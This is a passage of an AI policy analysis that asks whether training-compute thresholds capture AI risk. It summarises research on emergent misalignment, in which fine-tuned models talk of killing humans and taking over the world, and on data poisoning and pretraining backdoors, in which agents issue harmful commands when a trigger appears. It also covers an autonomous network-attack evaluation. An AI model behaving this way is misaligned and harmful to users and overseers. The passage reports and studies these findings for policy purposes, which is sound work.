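| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. A single A100 chip could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in under two days at its rated speed, and nobody has shown that such rapid improvement can last three years. But even the slowest rate, g = 3, matters for legislation, because a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach when the EU's AI Act became law in 2024 would take about 10^24 now.

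Falling prices can make progress look even faster. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that these drops also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. Price drops are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date.

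### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

A 2025 article by Google DeepMind staff and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that occasional adjustments to compute thresholds won't be enough because developers have changed the whole training process. Such adjustments could work if only pretraining efficiency were changing. According to the article, some kinds of training add more ability per operation than others, developers spend compute on work that the usual count leaves out, and a model's abilities in use depend on its tools and on how much computation it gets for each task.

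Reasoning training is the clearest example of unequal returns. It typically uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with added reasoning training and more computing time per answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

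California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but adding up operations gives each one equal weight. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace can't continue once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget. From then on, gains in reasoning will require large increases in total compute, which a threshold can detect.

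Epoch also concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone*, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress for the leading models. A rule that covered only OpenAI's largest training run would have applied to the weaker model, though a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered both.

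Post-training can also change a model's abilities using almost no compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers written by a Google Gemini model. They selected these from 59,029 for being difficult, varied and well presented. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 50%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%.

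Training on 1,000 examples selected at random, or on the 1,000 with the longest reasoning, gave AIME scores roughly 30% lower in relative terms than training on the chosen 1,000. Using all 59,000 was little better than using the chosen set. Only about 54% of the answers in that set were correct, so the model seems to have learned a way of working more than a set of facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason.

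At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in 26 minutes, which is 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold and 1/4,000 of the draft superintelligence treaty's limit on post-training. The treaty would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, so inspectors might know about the machines, but they would still have to notice a job lasting less than half an hour. This figure excludes the compute used to pretrain Qwen and Gemini. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone can improve a strong model after release with little compute, but not that they could build one from scratch with so little.

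### More computation at the time of use

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the model's AIME score further, from 50% to 56.7%, or two more problems, without any more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program prevented it from stopping and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. The gains levelled off after about six interruptions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

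Legal thresholds for training compute don't count the computation a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or generate many answers. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. If they were accurate, a developer could stay well below every threshold in force and still offer the capability to anyone willing to pay for the extra computation.

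Extra thinking helps with some tasks more than others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found, across 14 reasoning models, that it does not yet work well for tasks that depend on knowledge. Model size also still matters. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger models could solve harder arithmetic and algorithmic problems, although the gains were less than proportional to size.

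A developer can make up for gaps in a model's knowledge by giving it a search tool or, as Hooker points out, by putting whole books into its prompt. Software that lets a model write and run code, or work through a long task step by step, also adds ability without more training. A different company can make these additions long after the original developer has reported its training compute.

Users have to pay for computation each time they run a model. Someone with a modest model and a large budget might solve one difficult problem, but solving thousands would take many chips. Scarce hardware therefore still limits large-scale misuse, even when the training run was small.

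### Distillation from a larger model

Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early "student" model that kept 97% of the performance of its larger "teacher" with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one. Most rules don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, GPT-4o generated this data using compute equivalent to about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute. The rule doesn't add the compute used to train GPT-4o itself, and probably couldn't sensibly do so, because almost any small model that learned from a frontier model would then cross the threshold, however limited its abilities. But this exclusion also means that a small model that has learned something dangerous from a frontier model can stay below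 the threshold.

Compute spent on reward models can also go uncounted. These separate models score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Epoch notes that their quality strongly affects what the trained model learns.

Distillation is better at spreading an existing ability than at producing a new one, because it usually depends on a more capable model that already exists. The final s1 model, which learned from Gemini's reasoning, scored 56.7% on the AIME, compared with 60% for Gemini.

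### Where new dangers appear first

Defenders of compute thresholds rely on this difference between new and existing abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a response to criticism like Hooker's, accepts that some small models outperform larger ones but argues that the most capable models have come from the largest training runs, so new dangers will probably appear there first. Testing every model instead of only the largest would catch a few more dangerous ones, but many start-ups couldn't afford the tests.

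Better algorithms don't undermine this argument, because the largest developers can use them too and may gain more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. Other improvements, such as a better method for adjusting parameters, helped about equally at every scale.

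The decay formula can also estimate how much warning a threshold gives. If a capability first appears in a run of F FLOP and the threshold is T, developers can reproduce it below the threshold after ln(F/T) / ln g years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If a dangerous capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, developers could reproduce it below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 2.1 years at g = 3, or about seven months at g = 60.

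According to the same report, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, new dangers that appear next year would first require around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that requirement would take between one year and 3.6 years to fall below 10^25. A fixed threshold can therefore give longer warning of each new generation of dangers, even as older dangers become possible with less compute than the threshold. This works only if the danger comes from general ability and someone finds it when testing the large model. A specialised tool such as MegaSyn could create a new danger with very little compute.

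The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives only indirect evidence of this warning time, that is, of how soon someone can reproduce an ability with less compute. Epoch has measured the lag for general capability, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured it for cyber skills. Open-weight developers carry out very large training runs too, so a model that catches up may have used as much compute as the one it matches. Its developer may also have distilled a closed model, and closed developers may hold a model back for months before anyone outside can measure it. The lag is still useful for estimating when an ability will be available in open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

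### Fixed and updated thresholds

A fixed compute threshold set below the largest training runs can pick out the models most likely to have new general abilities, but the regulator's workload grows quickly as more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. The regulator will increasingly spend its time on models no longer near the frontier.

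Updating the threshold every year can help, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Transformer would raise it when tests of the latest models find nothing dangerous, which keeps the number of reviews manageable. *The Closing Window* points out that a threshold meant to keep a known danger out of reach must fall as training becomes more efficient. A legislature that wants both would need two thresholds, one to raise and one to lower.

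Regulators need a good estimate of g to lower a threshold at the right speed, and nobody has one. If they assume 3 and the true figure is 16, the threshold will be about 28 times too high after two years. If they assume 16 and the true figure is 3, it will be too low by the same factor and catch many harmless projects. *The Closing Window* warns that a dangerous model could eventually need only a single consumer graphics chip, in which case no enforceable threshold would be low enough.

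Instead of fixed thresholds, Hooker would have regulators examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on several measures that include tests for specific risks. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60% of median income. A percentage cutoff would give regulators a predictable share of models to examine, but a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify. The share would also stay the same whether all of the leading models were dangerous or none were. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that laws allow officials to replace the metric as well as update the threshold.

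No compute threshold, fixed or updated, can reflect a 26-minute fine-tuning run or a search tool added after release, or separate a model with good safety training from one with none. For reasons like these, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Supporters of a ceiling can argue that a wide safety margin makes up for a poor measure, but the margin would shrink as training became more efficient. A hundredfold margin would last 4.2 years at g = 3 and just over one year at g = 60, unless governments also slowed research into training efficiency.

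## Which safety problems already appear in small models?

A limit on training compute protects only against dangers that need a large training run, however wide its safety margin. At least three kinds of harm don't need one. Researchers have made small language models broadly harmful with a few minutes of extra training, a small drug-discovery tool has generated toxic molecules, and offenders use image generators to make sexual images of children. Other dangers, such as a long unaided attack on a computer network, have so far appeared only in the most capable models.

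### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes answers about killing humans and taking over the world. It also reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards to show the effect, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

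OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and also found it after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to prevent by skimming the training data.

GPT-4o is a large model, with perhaps 200 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same three datasets on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on each dataset and asked each copy 168 questions outside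 its training subject, eight times each. Another language model judged the answers, and nonsense didn't count as misaligned. The three copies gave misaligned answers 27%, 27% and 35% of the time.

This took very little compute. The medical copy needed 397 updates of 16 examples each. Even if every example had been as long as the program allowed, that would be 13 million tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula. A single H100 could do that in four minutes at its rated speed. Pretraining took far more, but still not much by the standards of the law. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 gives up to 18 trillion training tokens, which puts the 3-billion-parameter model at about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would take 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's indicator for general-purpose models.

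The effect also appears in mid-sized models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

Language models wrote most of these datasets, so the misalignment might have come from something peculiar to machine-written text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using answers people had posted to a chemistry question site. Fine-tuning on the lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests human error is enough to produce it. But the highest-voted answers to the same questions also caused some, so part of the misalignment probably comes from further training of any kind.

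### How robust the effect is

Mixing in ordinary data seems to weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on Turner's three kinds of advice, but half of each dataset was ordinary chat. Only one of the six models showed significant misalignment, at 18%, so a company that mixes its data this way may never see the problem.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model and then tried to reverse it. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to work, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests and found no strong change. The fine-tuned model endangered its users by giving dangerous answers to harmless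 questions, but it wasn't clearly more useful to someone who wanted help with a crime.

Stopping fine-tuning early can often prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested saved checkpoints and found that models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This never worked for models trained on bad medical advice, because the harmful behaviour was too close to what the training taught.

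### Whether small models are less prone to it

The evidence on model size is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and twice compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all twelve, the larger ones more severely.

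Some of the medical result may not be emergent at all. Many of the test questions concerned harm and human safety, which is close to what reckless medical advice teaches directly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this by dropping test items from the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behaviour they calculated:

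Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is misaligned after fine-tuning. Dividing by 1 − r adjusts for models that already misbehave often and so have less room to get worse.

Model size explained little of the variation in scores. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores were 0.22 for a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.20 for a 32-billion one and 0.31 for a 70-billion one. A 14-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 0.57, but it also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. A 27-billion-parameter model barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method altered less of its unusual architecture. Copies trained on good answers to the same questions scored near zero, so the bad answers caused most of the damage.

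These results don't really contradict the size effect that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because that effect came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. They also trained each model only once on each dataset. The evidence is patchy, but training on bad advice seems able to misalign models of almost any size, while training on insecure code may do so reliably only in very large ones.

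A "very large" model in this study can still be below the legal thresholds. The largest was DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek reports that the underlying V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

Another route to misalignment does depend on size. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own answers, produced with the cue "Excellent". Compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, and fell slightly in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion. The small models complied more often to begin with, so the slight fall doesn't make the smallest one safe.

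Small models may also be harder to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples were needed to reduce risky behaviour to a target level. For risky dispositions, the number fell roughly as N^−0.52, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about 70% fewer examples. The smallest model lost general ability during the correction and met the target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. This was a pilot, and the fitted curve only summarises the sizes tested.

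### Chemical and biological design tools

A chatbot with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to help a weapons maker much, but a specialised scientific model could. The best-known example is the 2022 demonstration in which MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, generated molecules predicted to be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, which covers computational methods for finding cancer drugs, stresses that nobody made or tested any of them. The demonstration therefore showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted or that anyone could manufacture them.

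*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning in chemistry as accessible to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. It adds that discussion of misuse over the past two decades has mostly concerned biology and advanced AI, with less attention to chemistry.

Biological design tools propose proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* and put 13, most of them fully open, in the group of greatest concern. These ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and an attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work. Hooker's example of a biological model that is large but apparently no riskier suggests that compute is a poor way to sort such tools.

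### Sexual images of real people and children

Image generators are already being used to cause harm on a large scale. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of this kind, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. The videos often show real, recognisable victims, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

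Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF confirmed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. By then, children had also sent a removal service 420 reports of apparently faked or manipulated explicit images of themselves, already more than the 397 it received in 2025. These figures cover only what analysts found and children reported, not all the material that exists, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

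Image generators can be small. Stability AI reported using 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed, the training would have used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Newer image and video generators probably took more compute to train.

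Large companies' products have caused the same kind of harm. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that X restricted image editing by its Grok chatbot in January 2026, after people used it to sexualise pictures of women and children. The British regulator Ofcom continued its investigation. A compute threshold might well cover the company behind such a product, but it would do little to prevent this harm if the resulting duties concerned only catastrophic risks. California's law, for example, requires large developers to say how they handle those risks, but not whether their image editors will sexualise pictures of people.

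### An attack that only leading models have completed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates it would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16.

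In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Checkpoints with the same model name can therefore differ considerably in ability.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company because it had no active defenders and didn't penalize models for setting off alerts. AISI had also given the models network access and told them to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that the test couldn't establish more than that.

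AISI compared leading companies' models, so its results are only indirect evidence about small ones. Still, if the best models couldn't finish the task until spring 2026, a model with 3 billion parameters would be very unlikely to. Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's training compute, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered both it and Opus 4.6, so a regulator couldn't have used the threshold to tell which of the two would finish. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so the computation used to run the model mattered too.

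### Severity and the compute line

| Problem | How severe could the harm be? | Would a threshold of 10^25 FLOP catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in a small model | Injury or loss to people who follow its advice | No |
| Chemical design tools | Many deaths, if someone can make and spread the chemical | No |
| Biological design tools | Possibly an epidemic, if the laboratory work succeeds | Very unlikely |
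| Sexual image generators | Grave harm to each victim, with thousands of images already found | Often not, and the duties may not fit |
| Unaided network attack | Serious damage to weakly defended organisations, perhaps many at once | Probably, for now |

The severity of a possible harm doesn't correspond to the compute used in training. Chemical and biological design tools, some of which need very little compute, could cause some of the worst outcomes in the table, but those outcomes are also the least proven. Image abuse is thoroughly documented, and it harms people one at a time. A legislator who cares only about catastrophes could reasonably leave image abuse out of a law on frontier models, but that reason wouldn't justify leaving out the design tools.

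Emergent misalignment is harder to classify because its severity depends on the model and how it is used. A misaligned 3-billion-parameter model can give someone dangerous medical advice. The same fault could be much worse in a model able to complete AISI's simulated attack, particularly if its owner let it act without supervision. A compute threshold would cover the large model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the model's compute total.

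### Whether other laws cover the rest

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and, like Heim and Koessler, leave other harms to other laws. The strength of that answer depends on which laws exist.

Rules that don't depend on training compute work best for sexual images. In the UK, child sexual abuse material is illegal whether or not AI made it. The government has also made it illegal to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison, the Free Press Journal reports. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

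Existing UK offences mostly cover people who make or share child sexual abuse material, or who build a model for that purpose. They do much less about a developer who releases a general image generator with weak safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation wants the UK to require companies to test models for this kind of abuse and build in safeguards before the public can use them.

The main legal remedy for emergent misalignment is compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026, so someone injured by a defective AI system may be able to claim damages. Medical-device rules may also apply if a company sells the model for diagnosis or treatment. But the EU's one-third rule for modified models wouldn't make the company a provider, because the cutoff is nearly half a million times the compute used in fine-tuning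 like Haseeb and Tahir's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has for decades banned developing, making and stockpiling chemical weapons. It covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including newly invented ones. Many countries also restrict particular compounds and their ingredients. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similarly broad ban. These treaties address people and governments that pursue weapons, and don't require the developer of an ordinary drug-design tool to test it for misuse or limit who can download it.

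The AI laws described earlier don't fill that gap. A narrow design tool isn't a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, which also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Such tools fall far below California's threshold. The revoked US order might have covered a few of the largest biological models. So the defenders' answer is weakest for the small models that could do the most damage.

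Supporters of compute thresholds want developers to test large models for hacking skills, even though breaking into a computer network is already a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and other laws. They have good reason to, because police may never find the attacker and a conviction wouldn't undo the damage. The same reasoning applies to someone who uses a small model to design a poison. The existence of another law therefore matters less than whether it places a duty on someone who could prevent the harm in time.

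Defenders of the threshold are right, though, that lowering it would be a bad remedy, since it would cover many harmless models and still not cover four minutes of fine-tuning. A rule for chemical and biological design tools would work better if it selected them by their purpose or by the data their developers use.

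## Which training-data problems do not depend on scale?

A rule that selects projects by their training data could also cover faults that a model of any size can pick up from that data. Developers can prevent some of these faults with little effort before training but struggle to remove them afterwards.

### Poisoned documents

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. Data poisoning means planting material there, or in a later training set, to change how a model behaves. Attackers often want a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a code phrase appears in its input.

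*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to write gibberish after a code phrase and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For this joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained the models from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, then the code phrase, then gibberish.

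By the usual formula, the smallest model took about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and the largest about 2 × 10^22. The largest model used almost 500 times as much compute, but the number of documents needed stayed about the same. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

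If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the dataset, extra data doesn't dilute the poison, and it gives attackers more places to plant their documents. The largest models then get no protection from their larger datasets, so a compute threshold can't separate vulnerable models from safe ones.

Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose the largest model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each. An inspector who read 100,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

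The experiment tested only a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, writing gibberish, and its largest model was trained with about 1/500 of the compute in the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into a training set at all.

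### Later tests of poisoning

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to get planted text into training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, then ran the pages through filters like those developers use. They estimated that a comment aimed at a random page had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot of spam but possible with automated posting.

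More harmful backdoors are also possible, though they seem to take more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to make the finished agent issue a harmful command in certain circumstances, and kept all later training clean. In the more successful of two versions, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, while the 0.6-billion-parameter agent did so on 13%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a test of general ability wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

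That poison amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the less successful version of the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

Evidence on whether clean post-training removes the poison is mixed, so developers can't count on it. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, however, became stronger with size. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on human preferences switched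 off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors, describes others that survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to expose them.

The constant number also applies only to some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how corrupted data lowers a model's general quality when there is no backdoor. They found that the share of corrupted data mattered and that larger models were more sensitive to it.

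### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Harmful material can also enter a dataset without an attack. A German non-profit compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the public web. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion, whose first version was far below the EU's compute threshold. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the list linked to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, as Fortune (2023) reported. Outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media (2024).

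The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries, and they remained even though LAION had filtered the list for illegal material before releasing it. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) linked the discovery to developers' wider failure to keep or share clear records of their training data. Without such records, outsiders can't tell which models were trained on a dataset later found to be contaminated.

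LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against lists of known abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION removed 2,236 links, as The Decoder reported in *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Such matching finds only images that investigators have already catalogued.

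Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that same month, but copies already downloaded still work. Developers who check a dataset before training avoid this problem for the images they find.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Inspectors can recognise an abuse image, but they may see nothing wrong with data that causes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the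 teacher's trait. Misalignment could spread in the same way, which matters because developers increasingly train models on other models' output.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result and extended it to politicians. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on a neutral teacher's numbers, and in 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him. A model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight further kinds of task, though not for every trait. In text summaries, for example, a preference for whales passed on almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.

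The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on instead of the whole model. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only about 1% under different instructions.

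However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters of a small model. They also found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

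The main risk is therefore that a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related model that has a hidden fault. Reading the data is unlikely to reveal the fault. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell the biased teacher's numbers from neutral ones. A reviewer would learn more from a record of which model produced the data and how that model behaved in tests.

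### Memorised text

Memorisation depends partly on scale. A language model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and other private details. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, compared related models with up to 6 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages that a model could complete exactly by about 19 percentage points. The models also memorised more of the text that was repeated in their data. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

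A compute threshold would cover the models that memorise most, but smaller models can also leak private text. By 2020, researchers had extracted personal details from GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on patient records may create a more serious privacy risk than a company that trains a much larger one on encyclopaedias.

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation in models of any size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing exact and near duplicates for this reason, along with sensitive personal details. Removing personal details is also necessary because a model can memorise something that appears only once.

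### Filtering before training

A developer who finds private or dangerous material in a dataset after training can delete it, but the model will still have learned from it. Retraining from scratch is expensive. The alternative is "unlearning", which tries to suppress particular knowledge in a finished model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes it as brittle because people can often recover the knowledge by rephrasing questions or fine-tuning the model further, sometimes even on unrelated tasks. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models.

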